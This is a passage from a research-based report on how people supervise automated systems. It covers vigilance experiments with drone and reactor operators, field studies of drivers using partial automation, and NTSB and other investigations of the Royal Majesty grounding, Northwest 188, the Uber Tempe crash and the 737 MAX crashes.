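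Hart's conclusion that the law does not hold for low workload in this kind of job goes too far. The quiet sessions had two hostile targets in four hours and the busy ones had five in ten minutes, so a perfect result was much easier in the quiet sessions. The three groups in the long experiment also ended up equally busy, so comparing them could not test the law either. The wide spread of scores is more informative. Average performance held up reasonably well, but one person in six failed at a central part of the job, and that failure rate would matter more to an employer responsible for safety.

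### An alarm after hours of quiet

The results of a nuclear control-room experiment were less favorable to distracted operators. In *Operator Performance in Long Duration Control Operations*, Thornburg, Peterse and Liu had 36 people with no experience of nuclear plants monitor a simulated reactor for four hours. Each faced one alarm, after 1.5, 2.5 or 3.5 hours, and had to clear it by following a written procedure designed to take about 20 minutes. Half could read, browse the internet and use their phones or laptops. The others worked in what the industry calls a sterile environment, where they had access to nothing unrelated to the task.

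The table turns the reported percentages into numbers of people who cleared the alarm.

| Time of the alarm | Sterile environment | Distractions available |
|---|---|---|
| After 1.5 hours | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| After 2.5 hours | 5 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| After 3.5 hours | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| All | 14 of 18 | 8 of 18 |

The overall difference between the two environments was barely statistically significant. Those who succeeded took 41 minutes on average in the sterile environment and 68 with distractions available. This is better evidence about distraction than the drone experiment, because the researchers decided who had access to phones and books, while Hart could only compare people who had chosen to be more or less distracted.

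Participants also succeeded less often the later the alarm came, but the figures for the latest alarm exaggerate this decline. The session ended after four hours, so people whose alarm came after three and a half had only 30 minutes to clear it, while successful participants took 51 minutes on average. This limit has less effect on the drop between the first two rows. The gap between the environments looks much wider in the second row than in the first. That would fit with distractions doing more harm as the hours passed, but six people in each cell are too few to show that they did.

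Across both conditions, participants looked at something unrelated for 44 per cent of the time, the same share as in Hart's experiment. Those without phones or books often looked round the laboratory instead. How much attention someone had paid before the alarm did not reliably predict how they dealt with it, so the sterile environment did not work simply by making people watch the reactor. A book or an online conversation may be harder to put out of mind than a laboratory wall, and may still compete with the procedure for attention after the alarm has sounded.

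Distraction may also matter more when the response is difficult. An MIT dissertation, *Modeling human attention and performance in automated environments with low task loading*, compared a mathematical model of attention with data from several simulations, including one of accidents at a nuclear plant. In the model, lower attention led to worse performance in an emergency, and the effect was larger when the task was hard. That would help explain the different results for drones and reactors, since a drone operator can identify a target with a few clicks but a reactor operator has to work through a long procedure to clear an alarm. The explanation is plausible but relies on the model, because Thornburg and colleagues found no clear link between attention and performance when they looked for one directly.

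### Reminders, breaks and choosing the right people

The runner-up's success suggested that designers could prompt other operators to glance back at their screens. *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control* (Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues, 2012) tested this with nine MIT students, who each did two four-hour sessions with the same drone software. In only one session, they heard chimes through wireless headphones. The rate of the chimes rose and fell in a regular cycle meant to encourage the runner-up's pattern of switching.

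The chimes made no statistically significant difference to the students' scores, which were if anything lower with the chimes. They also didn't change how the students divided their attention overall. The students had little need for a remedy, since they were distracted only 12 per cent of the time. Some found it confusing when the chimes sounded while they were already working on the display.

One student was much more distracted than the rest, at 31 per cent in the session with chimes, and he did look at the display more when the chimes came more often. He scored above the group's average with the chimes and below it without them. But his own score was lower with the chimes, and he did that session first, so practice could account for the difference. Results from one person only justify running another experiment. Mkrtchyan and colleagues proposed testing people who struggle to pay attention,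 and considered alerts that would respond to what the operator is doing. An alert that sounds only when someone has not looked for several minutes would at least avoid interrupting people who are already watching.

Other proposed remedies have even less evidence from long sessions. Hart suggested handing tasks back to operators during quiet periods. Parasuraman's group had found that this improved monitoring, but only in sessions of up to two hours. Thornburg and colleagues suggested shorter shifts or frequent breaks, but their experiment tested neither.

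Employers might instead look for people who tolerate boredom well. MIT News reports that conscientiousness was common among the best performers in the drone experiment, though Cummings worried that conscientious people might hesitate to fire a weapon. Hart found that people who played video games at least once a week were slower to destroy hostile targets or destroyed fewer of them, perhaps because they were used to more stimulation.

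The other two drone experiments give little support for selecting operators by personality. Among the nine students who heard the chimes, the best and worst performers had the same score on a test of how easily they became bored. In the larger experiment by Wohleber and colleagues, people's state of mind at the time predicted their performance, but their personality traits did not. Those in more distress did worse when the task was demanding. If that holds for working operators, a supervisor may learn more from asking how someone is coping during a shift than from a personality test taken before hiring.

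### From one afternoon to years of shifts

Although long for laboratory studies, these simulations are shorter than the work they represent. MIT News reports that Predator drone crews work shifts of up to 12 hours, and quotes Lawrence Spinetta, a former squadron commander, as saying that watching one suspected hiding place could take months.

Student volunteers may do worse than working operators for reasons unrelated to boredom. They have little training, and nobody is hurt if they fail. Thornburg and colleagues suspected that brief training and confusingly written procedures made their results more variable. A licensed operator who has practised the same procedure many times on a simulator would probably clear an alarm faster than a student, with or without a phone on the desk.

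In other ways, the students had an easier job. The task was new to them, cameras were running, and they could win a prize. They also knew that the session would end in a few hours and could expect something to happen before then. Hart's participants could find one new target an hour, or four in a session. Someone whose machine fails once a year would need four years to see that many failures, and the research on rare targets suggests that such a person would miss more of them.

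Familiarity may also reduce attention from one session to the next. The students who tried the chimes watched the display less in their second session than in their first. After a single afternoon, several explained that they now knew the system and could monitor it less while still feeling sure that they were meeting their objectives. The experiment cannot show whether their attention would have kept falling or settled at a level good enough for the job.

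Workplace evidence shows that operators get bored, but it does not show how much harm this does. Hart cites a survey in which 92 per cent of Predator pilots reported moderate to total boredom, and notes that even four-hour shifts left crews bored and tired. Hart also mentions a study of American air traffic controllers in which a high percentage of errors caused by poor planning or lapses of attention occurred when traffic was simple. This could mean that quiet periods are dangerous, or just that controllers spend much of their time in them. Comparing errors per hour in quiet and busy traffic would help settle the question.

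An older simulation, reported in *Crew Simulations for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (UAV) Applications*, came closer to the length of real shifts and showed less of a problem. Four two-person crews each carried out three missions of 8 to 10 hours, and their performance did not decline over a mission or from one day to the next. Eight people are too few to rule out a moderate decline, and each had a partner to share the watching, unlike the students at their separate screens. The results did suggest possible problems at night, when a working operator may be short of sleep as well as bored.

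## Field and test-track studies of drivers who can take back control

Partly automated cars are the most common machines that an operator can override at any moment. Researchers have recorded people driving them in ordinary traffic for a month or more, much longer than any laboratory session. Others have staged emergencies on a test track to see what drivers do when the car fails to react.

### What the car does and how the driver takes over

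A partly automated car keeps to a set speed, slows down behind other vehicles and steers to stay in its lane. Engineers call this Level 2 automation because the car helps with two tasks, speed and steering. Adaptive cruise control, which manages only speed and distance, is Level 1. Tesla's Autopilot and Volvo's Pilot Assist are Level 2 systems. The version of Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" that US regulators were investigating in early 2026 is also Level 2, according to Ott (2026), *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*.

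The driver has to watch the road throughout, because these systems can miss a stationary car or an object in the lane without giving any warning.

Drivers can take over just by pressing the brake or turning the wheel. *Modeling Driver-Automation Interaction using A Naturalistic Multimodal Driving Dataset* (2022), which covered about 97 hours of driving by two people, found that even small steering movements or changes of speed disengaged Autopilot. Drivers can therefore override it by accident. One Tesla user interviewed for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* found it hard to show the car that they were holding the wheel without also switching Autopilot off. Volvo has moved towards shared control through software updates that let drivers steer more before the car stops steering for them.

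### Where drivers look

*A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* (Morando, Gershon and colleagues, 2021) examines 290 occasions when drivers switched off Autopilot on a highway without an urgent reason. Carscoops reports that the wider MIT project behind this work used cameras to record Tesla Model S and Model X owners around Boston for a year or more, over almost 500,000 miles.

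Drivers took longer glances away from the road when Autopilot was on, and fewer off-road glances related to driving. Most of their off-road glances were downwards or at the central screen for reasons unrelated to driving, and 22 per cent of these lasted more than two seconds. Without Autopilot, the figure was 4 per cent, according to a blog post about the study, *important issue with teslas autopilot* (2021). Researchers have linked glances of more than two seconds to a higher risk of crashing. At 110 kilometres an hour, a car covers about 60 metres in two seconds.

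Comparing the same drivers just before and just after they take over removes many differences between people and roads. But drivers often take over because driving is about to get harder, for instance at an exit, and they would then look away less in any car. Some of the difference in how much they look away may therefore be due to the road.

Morando and Victor, in *A Bayesian reference model for visual time-sharing behaviour*, found that automation made little difference to how drivers alternated between looking at the road and looking elsewhere. The share of time they spent looking ahead, about 80 per cent in routine driving, was also similar in automated and manual driving. That share can stay the same even if the length of glances changes. Over 50 seconds, a driver who looks away ten times for one second each watches the road for 80 per cent of the time, as does a driver who looks away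 four times for two and a half seconds each. The second driver is more likely to miss a car braking ahead.

### How habits change over a month

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US non-profit, worked with MIT to study how drivers' behaviour changes as they get used to automation. For the first study, *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) lent ten volunteers a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports that automation made little or no difference to the volunteers' attention at first. After a month of using Pilot Assist, they were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the beginning.

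Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024), in *Rinse and repeat*, extended the study to 29 drivers and about 8,600 miles on highways. Group A, an updated version of the original sample, drove before two updates to the car's software, group B between them, and group C after both. Analysts used video to record when drivers were using their hands and eyes for something else, such as a phone, the car's controls, food or grooming. The table gives the percentage of driving time drivers spent this way.

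| | By hand, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | By hand, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (10 drivers) | 12.1 | 5.7 | 16.8 | 18.8 |
| Group B (10 drivers) | 12.8 | 7.4 | 9.6 | 24.7 |
| Group C (9 drivers) | 15.2 | 31.8 | 18.7 | 33.7 |

At first, drivers in groups A and B were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it, but by the second fortnight they were more distracted with it. With Pilot Assist on, the odds that a group B driver was doing something other than driving rose by a factor of 4.4 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.2 to 15.8). The rise in group A was not quite statistically significant. Drivers in group C were distracted about a third of the time from the start.

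The increases in groups A and B are based on very little driving with Pilot Assist. In the second fortnight, group A used it for a total of about an hour and group B for about 36 minutes. Group B's 24.7 per cent is about nine minutes of activity, nearly all of it eating, grooming and similar tasks. The group's use of phones and the car's controls fell. Group C used Pilot Assist for almost 26 hours over the month, so its figures are more reliable. They show a high level of distraction but no clear increase.

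The study cannot show why group C differed. These drivers had newer software, drove more than twice as much, and received training that emphasized the benefits of the automation, whereas the other two groups heard more about its limitations. Any of these differences could have made group C more relaxed.

Drivers also chose when to switch Pilot Assist on. Someone who was going to eat a sandwich anyway may turn it on first. In that case the automation didn't cause the distraction, and it might even make eating while driving safer. An experimenter could settle this by deciding at random when the automation is available.

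### Warnings, lockouts and how drivers adapt

Most cars with partial automation monitor the driver and give warnings that become more insistent if ignored. Unlike the chimes that failed to help students supervising drones, these warnings respond to what the person is doing. The systems estimate attention indirectly, using a sensor in the steering wheel or a camera that tracks the driver's head or eyes.

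Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, examined how 14 people new to partial automation reacted to such warnings during a month with a 2020 Tesla Model 3. The participants drove 12,161 miles with Autopilot on. At the time, Autopilot monitored drivers through the force they applied to the steering wheel and did not use the car's cabin camera.

If the car detected no steering force, it first displayed a message and a flashing blue light. It added a tone within about 15 seconds, then two tones, and finally a continuous tone as it slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. Drivers could stop the sequence at any point before the lockout, usually by nudging the wheel.

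| Week | First-stage warnings only, per 1,000 miles | Warnings that escalated, per 1,000 miles | Lockouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 | 9 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 | 1 |

By the fourth week, drivers received about one first-stage warning every three miles, 26 per cent more than in the first week, but 64 per cent fewer warnings that escalated. They seem to have learned how long they could ignore a warning before it escalated. They still took a little under three seconds to put their hands back on the wheel, but they took them off again about a second sooner after the warning ended. Around first-stage warnings, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points over the month, and the share spent on activities unrelated to driving rose by 9.

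The warnings therefore prevented very long lapses but encouraged some drivers to take frequent short ones. That may be an improvement, since a driver is more likely to notice a hazard during several short lapses than during one long one. But the study had no group without warnings, so some of the change may reflect growing familiarity with the car. The lockouts are particularly hard to interpret because one driver had 12 of the 16.

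The sensor was also a poor test of attention. In about half of the first-stage warnings, the driver already had a hand on the wheel but was not turning it hard enough. Drivers could pass the check by using a scroll button, and in about 3 per cent of cases they moved the wheel with a knee or another part of the body. The warning drew their eyes from the road because it appeared on the central screen. They looked at the road 77 per cent of the time just before a first-stage warning and 56 per cent during it.

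Mueller and colleagues suggest that warnings might work better if they started sooner and escalated faster for drivers who keep triggering them. This could close the gaps that drivers learn to exploit, but also annoy people who are paying attention. A camera would avoid some of the false warnings, though it can only detect where someone is looking.

### Drivers who saw the obstacle and hit it

An experiment on a Swedish test track showed how much can go wrong even when drivers are looking at the road. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) had 106 Volvo employees supervise a modified Volvo XC90 that followed another car at up to 70 kilometres an hour. The researchers told the drivers to supervise the car at all times and explained that steering or braking would override the automation. The XC90 drove almost perfectly for half an hour. Then the car in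 front swerved around an obstacle, either an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag, leaving the driver about three seconds to react. The obstacle had been briefly visible from a bend several seconds earlier.

The first 30 drivers received only general instructions and no reminders to pay attention. More than a third of them looked away from the road for over eight seconds at least once, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. The car braked automatically, and only one driver had begun to steer before the braking began.

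For the other 76 drivers, the car did not brake. An experimenter in the back seat triggered reminders if any of them looked away too much. Sixteen had read a two-page manual on the car's limitations, and the other 60 had received training that explicitly covered objects the car would not detect. Drivers looked ahead more with the reminders, and none of the 16 looked away for more than eight seconds. Nevertheless, 21 of the 76 (28 per cent) hit the obstacle while looking at it.

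Requiring drivers to hold the wheel did not reduce crashes. Of the 30 trained drivers who had to hold it, 9 crashed, compared with 7 of the 30 who had no such requirement. Seven of the nine had their hands on the wheel as they approached the obstacle. The groups are too small to rule out a moderate benefit, but a large one is unlikely.

Most of those who crashed said afterwards that they had trusted the car or had realized too late that they needed to act. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) analysed the same 76 drivers in more detail. Of the 46 who reported high trust in the car's ability to handle the obstacle, 21 crashed. None of the 26 with low trust or the 4 in between crashed. Of those who crashed, 95 per cent said they had expected the car to act.

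The timing of their reactions also suggests that expectation mattered. High-trust and low-trust drivers first showed surprise at about the same moment, seven and a half seconds before reaching the obstacle. But the high-trust drivers waited longer for the car to respond, typically beginning to steer 1.1 seconds before reaching the obstacle, compared with 1.9 seconds for the low-trust drivers. Victor and colleagues compare the driver and the car to two badminton players who each leave the shuttlecock to the other.

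Most of these drivers noticed the problem, which is the first step in a successful override, but failed to understand it or to decide to step in. Half of the drivers in the 1999 simulated-highway study also failed to take over. A camera that checks where drivers look would have detected little wrong with the Volvo drivers just before they crashed.

Inattention still played a part. Pipkorn and colleagues cite a further analysis of these drivers, which found that 70 per cent of those who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road ahead during the preceding half hour. Trust in the car may lead drivers both to look away while nothing is happening and to expect the car to cope. Drivers who have not been following the traffic may also need longer to understand what an obstacle means once they see it.

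Brief experience of a failure did not protect drivers either. Halfway through the drive, each of the 16 drivers with the manual had their car drift into the next lane, and 6 of them did not stop it. Fifteen minutes later, 5 of the 16 hit the rubbish bag. Unlike the students who learned from an aid's wrong diagnoses, these drivers had to generalize from a steering failure to a braking failure.

The evidence on trust is the weakest, because drivers rated their trust after they had either hit or avoided the obstacle. A driver who had just hit a rubbish bag might explain doing nothing by exaggerating how much they had trusted the car. Drivers' expectations of the car are easier to believe, because it had driven faultlessly for half an hour.

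The 28 per cent figure does not apply directly to public roads. The participants worked for Volvo, a safety driver was in the car, and a few drivers suspected that hitting the obstacle would be harmless. The study also had no comparison group driving by hand. A more recent simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, included manual driving and found that drivers reacted to hazards significantly later with automation.

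### Crashes examined by the US regulator

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, began investigating Autopilot in August 2021 after Teslas using it had hit stationary emergency vehicles. Lincoln Daily News' *U.S. agency upgrades Tesla Autopilot safety probe, step before possible recall* (2022) reported that by June 2022 the agency had evidence that drivers in most of the crashes under review had complied with Tesla's warnings. Claims Journal's *US Agency Seeks Updated Responses from Tesla in Autopilot Probe* (2023) reported that in nine of 11 vehicles there was no sign of driver engagement and no warning until the last minute before the collision. In four, the car gave no visual or audible warning at all during the final period with Autopilot on.

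Tesla recalled every model equipped with Autopilot in December 2023. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) records that Tesla concluded the system's controls might be insufficient in some circumstances. When NHTSA closed its investigation, it blamed a mismatch between weak checks on drivers and a system that did enough of the driving to encourage their trust. Storyfa's *Tesla Autopilot Was Uniquely Risky—and May Still Be* quotes NHTSA's finding of "a trend of avoidable crashes" involving hazards that an attentive driver would have seen.

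The Volvo experiment suggests some caution about that last finding, because a driver can be looking at a hazard and still not brake. Stricter monitoring would help the drivers who looked away, but would do less for those who were waiting for the car to act.

Since the recall, NHTSA has also investigated Full Self-Driving. In October 2025 it opened an investigation into cars that ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road, and by December it was examining 62 complaints. Ott reports that many of the drivers involved in accidents said the car gave no warning before behaving erratically. In March 2026 NHTSA escalated another investigation, covering nine crashes in fog and other poor conditions in which the software did not promptly alert the driver. Associated Press' *Tesla faces wider probe of self-driving feature* (2026) reported that this could lead to a recall of 3.2 million vehicles,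 and that Tesla said newer software would have prevented three of the nine crashes. These investigations concern the software's behaviour as well as the driver's, so they reveal little about whether the 2023 recall made Autopilot drivers more attentive.

### Failures caught and failures missed

Measuring how well drivers supervise their cars requires knowing the share of dangerous failures they catch. NHTSA's crash files contain failures that drivers missed. *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*, an MIT analysis, has the opposite bias. It examined 18,928 Autopilot disengagements, identified 8,729 "tricky situations" and concluded that drivers remained vigilant enough to handle them. But a driver who missed a problem and was lucky might never have disengaged Autopilot, so the data could omit the incident. The two collections cover different drivers and trips, so combining them would not give the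 share caught.

Crash counts also mean little without the distance driven. Even a rate per mile could mislead, because people use partial automation mostly on highways, which have fewer fatal crashes per mile than other roads. A fair comparison would need similar drivers on similar roads with the automation on and off.

The people in these studies are unusual too. Tesla owners chose to buy the technology and may be keener on it than most drivers. The IIHS volunteers knew cameras were recording them, which probably made them more careful. The 29 Volvo drivers were highly educated. These differences could bias the results in either direction.

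Longer field trials would help, but they would need to be very large. Suppose a car makes one dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles, an invented figure, and its drivers catch 99 per cent of them. Researchers would have to record about 300,000 miles of automated driving for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one mistake that a driver missed. That is about 25 times the distance Mueller's 14 drivers covered with Autopilot on.

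## Accident investigations

Accident investigators reconstruct a single failure minute by minute, whereas field studies of drivers record a great deal of ordinary driving and very few failures. Investigators can often tell whether the person in charge failed to notice the problem, misunderstood it, hesitated, or could not carry out the override.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has published detailed reports on accidents involving a ship, an airliner and a test car whose supervisors could have taken over from the automation at any time. Indonesia and Ethiopia investigated two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in which the pilots tried to counteract the automation before they died.

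### The Royal Majesty, 1995

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at about noon on 9 June 1995. It ran aground near Nantucket Island at 22:25 the next day, 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. None of the 1,509 people aboard was hurt, but the accident cost about $7 million.

The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) attributes the navigation error to a GPS antenna cable that came loose about 52 minutes after departure. The GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimated the ship's position from its heading and speed without accounting for drift from wind and current. The receiver chirped for one second and then showed the small letters "DR" and "SOL" for the rest of the voyage. It was in the chart room behind the main console, and the installer had not connected it to a louder alarm. The autopilot steered by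 the estimated positions for 33 hours while the ship drifted off course at about half a knot.

The autopilot had its own alarm, which compared the GPS position with a separate dead-reckoning estimate and sounded if they differed by more than 200 metres. Once the GPS was also using dead reckoning, both estimates relied on the same compass and speed readings, so they agreed and the alarm did not sound. The officers plotted the ship's position on a chart every hour, but this was not an independent check either, because they took the position from the GPS receiver. A separate radio-navigation receiver, Loran-C, was working and could have revealed the error, but the NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately comparing its position with the GPS position.

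At about 18:45 the chief officer saw a radar target when and where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston shipping lanes. It was probably a different buoy, about 17 miles west of the lanes, but glare from the setting sun kept him from checking by eye. The second officer took over at 20:00. From about 20:30, lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights, which were on Nantucket and not normally visible from the lanes. The second officer acknowledged the reports but did not act on them.

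At 21:45 the captain asked the second officer whether he had seen the next buoy. The second officer said yes, although he had not. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Soon after 22:10 a lookout reported blue and white water ahead. At 22:20 the ship veered unexpectedly. The second officer immediately switched to manual steering, but the ship went aground five minutes later.

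The officer on watch could have taken the helm at any time during the voyage. The NTSB blamed the officers' overreliance on the automation, the second officer's failure to act on the warning signs, the company's training and the design of the equipment. Someone had also left the depth alarm set to zero, as it would be in port. At its usual setting of 3 metres, the alarm might have warned the second officer up to 40 minutes before the grounding.

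The investigators also drew on the "primary/backup inversion", which Wiener and Curry described in 1980. Operators with a backup alarm can come to rely on it and stop checking the instrument it backs up. On earlier voyages, poor GPS reception had usually set off the autopilot's alarm, so the officers had some reason to assume that reception was good when the alarm was silent.

### Northwest flight 188, 2009

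On 21 October 2009 an Airbus A320 with 144 passengers flew past Minneapolis at 37,000 feet while its pilots discussed their work schedules. The automation was working normally, following the route the pilots had programmed.

According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report*, a controller told the crew to change radio frequency at 18:56, and the first officer acknowledged the instruction at 18:57. He probably began to dial in the new frequency but never pressed the button to activate it. The captain was probably out of the cockpit at the time and so could not catch the mistake. After he returned, both pilots opened laptops, which the airline prohibited on the flight deck, and the first officer explained the new scheduling system. The captain thought the conversation had lasted about 15 minutes, but the aircraft was out of radio contact for 1 hour and 17 minutes.

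From 19:32 the airline's dispatchers sent a series of text messages, each of which flashed a light in the cockpit but made no sound. The aircraft also displayed at least nine silent messages about its position as it neared Minneapolis. It crossed the airport at 19:58, according to NTSB (2009), and at about 20:01 the autopilot reached the end of its programmed route and held its heading. The pilots realized where they were only when a flight attendant called to ask when they would land. They contacted a controller at 20:12 and landed without further trouble.

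Early accounts, including MPR News' *Pilots who overshot MSP airport were using laptops* (2009), put the overshoot at 150 miles, while FlightGlobal (2010) later reported more than 100 miles.

The NTSB found that the pilots had failed to monitor the radio, the instruments and the progress of the flight because they were distracted. It used the word "complacent" only for the air traffic controllers, who took almost half an hour to establish that the aircraft was out of contact and then were slow to tell their managers. Controllers said they could lose contact with an airliner several times in a shift and usually regained it quickly. Under their procedures, they were supposed to treat a flight as possibly suspicious after five minutes of silence, but they had learned from experience that silence was usually harmless.

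### The Uber test car in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had modified to drive itself killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat and could take control by steering, braking or pressing a button. The table draws on the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

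| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Travels at about 44 miles an hour | Looks down to where she had put her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 3.9 | Comes out of a bend and predicts that the object will stay in the next lane | Still looking down, though an attentive driver could now see the pedestrian |
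| 1.2 | Recognizes an emergency but holds off braking for one second | Still looking down |
| 1 | Still holding off | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Travels at 39 miles an hour | Turns the wheel |

The car never identified the woman as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. Uber had added the one-second delay before braking because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently and needlessly. If the car could not avoid a collision within its braking limit after that second, it did not brake hard to soften the impact. Uber relied on the operator to deal with such emergencies, but the car did not alert her when the delay began.

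Phone records showed that the operator was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards the phone. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and start to respond. This may overestimate how much looking at the road helps, since some drivers in the Volvo test-track experiment hit an obstacle they were looking at.

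The operator could take over quickly when alerted. About 19 minutes before the crash, the car sounded an alert that it was handing back control, and she took the wheel three seconds later. She had also completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself, so she had often seen it handle the route.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's weak safety culture as a contributing factor. Five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one. It also switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving. In a Volvo simulation that assumed ideal sensors, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements. Managers seldom looked at the video from inside the cars, although occasional checks had caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule in less than a year.

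### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, about 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people aboard. An automatic system on the aircraft, called MCAS, tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down if a sensor indicated that the aircraft was close to stalling. *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), by Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT), found that MCAS relied on a single sensor, which was faulty, and that Boeing had not told pilots about the system.

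The captain noticed something was wrong. His control column shook from take-off, warning of a stall, and the instruments on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed about speed and altitude. Once the crew had retracted the flaps, MCAS began to push the nose down. The captain used a switch on his control wheel to bring it back up, and MCAS pushed it down again a few seconds later. This happened more than 20 times. He then handed control to the first officer, who made weaker nose-up corrections, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

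Two switches between the pilots would have cut power to the motor moving the tail. Pilots had a standard procedure for using them when the motor ran continuously, but MCAS ran it intermittently, and the crew was dealing with several other warnings. Euronews (2019) reports that investigators found Boeing had never told the pilots how to respond quickly when the system malfunctioned. The crew had the authority and the means to switch it off, but did not know what was moving the tail.

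Shortly after Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, a sensor failed, and MCAS pushed the nose down. Boeing had already told airlines to use the cut-out switches against this fault, and the crew did so about two minutes into the flight.

Cutting power to the motor that moved the tail stopped MCAS but also disabled the pilots' electric switches for it. They then had to turn a wheel by hand while holding back a heavy control column. The engines were still near take-off power, and the aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air on the tail made the wheel too hard to turn. About two and a half minutes later, the crew restored electrical power, apparently to use the motor themselves. MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft hit the ground within half a minute, killing all 157 people aboard.

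Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, notes that the Indonesian report listed nine contributing factors. After the report appeared, Boeing described design changes under which MCAS would act only if two sensors agreed, would respond only once to a false reading, and would never push harder than a pilot could counter with the control column. The last change in effect let pilots override the system without first diagnosing it.

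### Where the overrides failed

All five crews and operators had formal authority over the automation, but their overrides failed at different steps.

| Case | Means of override | Time available | Where it failed | Complacency? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Royal Majesty | Switching to manual steering | About 33 hours | Noticing, then understanding the warning signs | Partly |
| Northwest 188 | Taking over the flight controls or radio | More than an hour | Noticing | Yes |
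| Uber test car | Steering or braking | 2 to 4 seconds | Noticing | Yes |
| Lion Air 610 | Two cut-out switches | Several minutes | Understanding | No |
| Ethiopian 302 | The same switches, then a hand wheel | A few minutes | Carrying out the override | No |

The Northwest pilots and the Uber operator were complacent, since their main job was to watch and they were looking at screens unrelated to it. The Royal Majesty's officers are a mixed case. They checked the ship's position every hour, as the captain required, but the check could not have revealed the fault. Plotting the position every half hour would not have helped, because they needed an independent source of information, which was available to them.

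The second officer's behaviour comes closest to a decision made too late. He had several reasons to doubt the display but took over only when the ship lurched. Investigators had only his testimony about what he was thinking, so it is hard to know whether he failed to grasp what the lights meant or suspected a problem and hoped it would go away.

The two MAX crews were not complacent about MCAS. They were already working hard against the fault, so more vigilance would have helped them little. The Lion Air crew needed to know that the system existed, and the Ethiopian crew needed a way to disconnect it that still let them move the horizontal stabilizer. Better monitoring of operators' attention, which might have prevented the Tempe crash, would not have helped either crew.

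### What accident reports leave out

Investigators seldom examine successful overrides. The night before the Lion Air crash, another crew flew the same aircraft with a similar fault. With a third pilot in the cockpit, they switched off the stabilizer trim motor and continued to Jakarta. Their entry in the maintenance log was incomplete, and engineers did not fix the problem. This override is widely known mainly because the aircraft crashed on its next flight.

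Accident files record only failures, so on their own they exaggerate how often operators fail to watch. In an invented example, operators face 1,000 hazards and are attentive for 900 of them. They catch 99 per cent of hazards when attentive and half when inattentive. This leads to 9 crashes with an attentive operator and 50 with an inattentive one, so an investigator who reads every crash report will find inattention in 85 per cent of them. Yet the operators were attentive for 90 per cent of the hazards and prevented 941 crashes.

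The reports contain some of the data needed to calculate how often operators succeed in preventing collisions. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and its operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks. But the report does not include the number of times operators had to intervene to prevent a collision, so nobody can calculate the success rate.

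In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed that people who know how an event turned out overestimate how predictable it was. The misidentified buoy, the red lights and the discoloured water look like an obvious sequence to anyone who knows that the Royal Majesty ran aground. But the officers encountered them over several hours and two watches, while a map display showed the ship on course. The chief officer did not tell the second officer, who relieved him, how he had identified the first buoy, so the second officer had no reason to doubt the identification.

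Investigators can reduce this bias by asking what a competent person could have done with the information available at the time. The NTSB did this in Tempe by measuring sight lines and braking distances. It had no equally good way to measure how convincing the Royal Majesty's map had seemed.

"Complacency" can also be used in place of an explanation. The NTSB called the Uber operator's distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". Video and phone records prove that she was not watching the road, so the judgement is not circular in the way Dekker and Hollnagel criticized, but the records do not prove that the automation made her stop watching. She put the phone in place before the drive began, and some people watch videos while driving ordinary cars. The studies the NTSB cites make its explanation plausible, but one case cannot show what the same person would have done in an ordinary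 car.

### Who takes the blame

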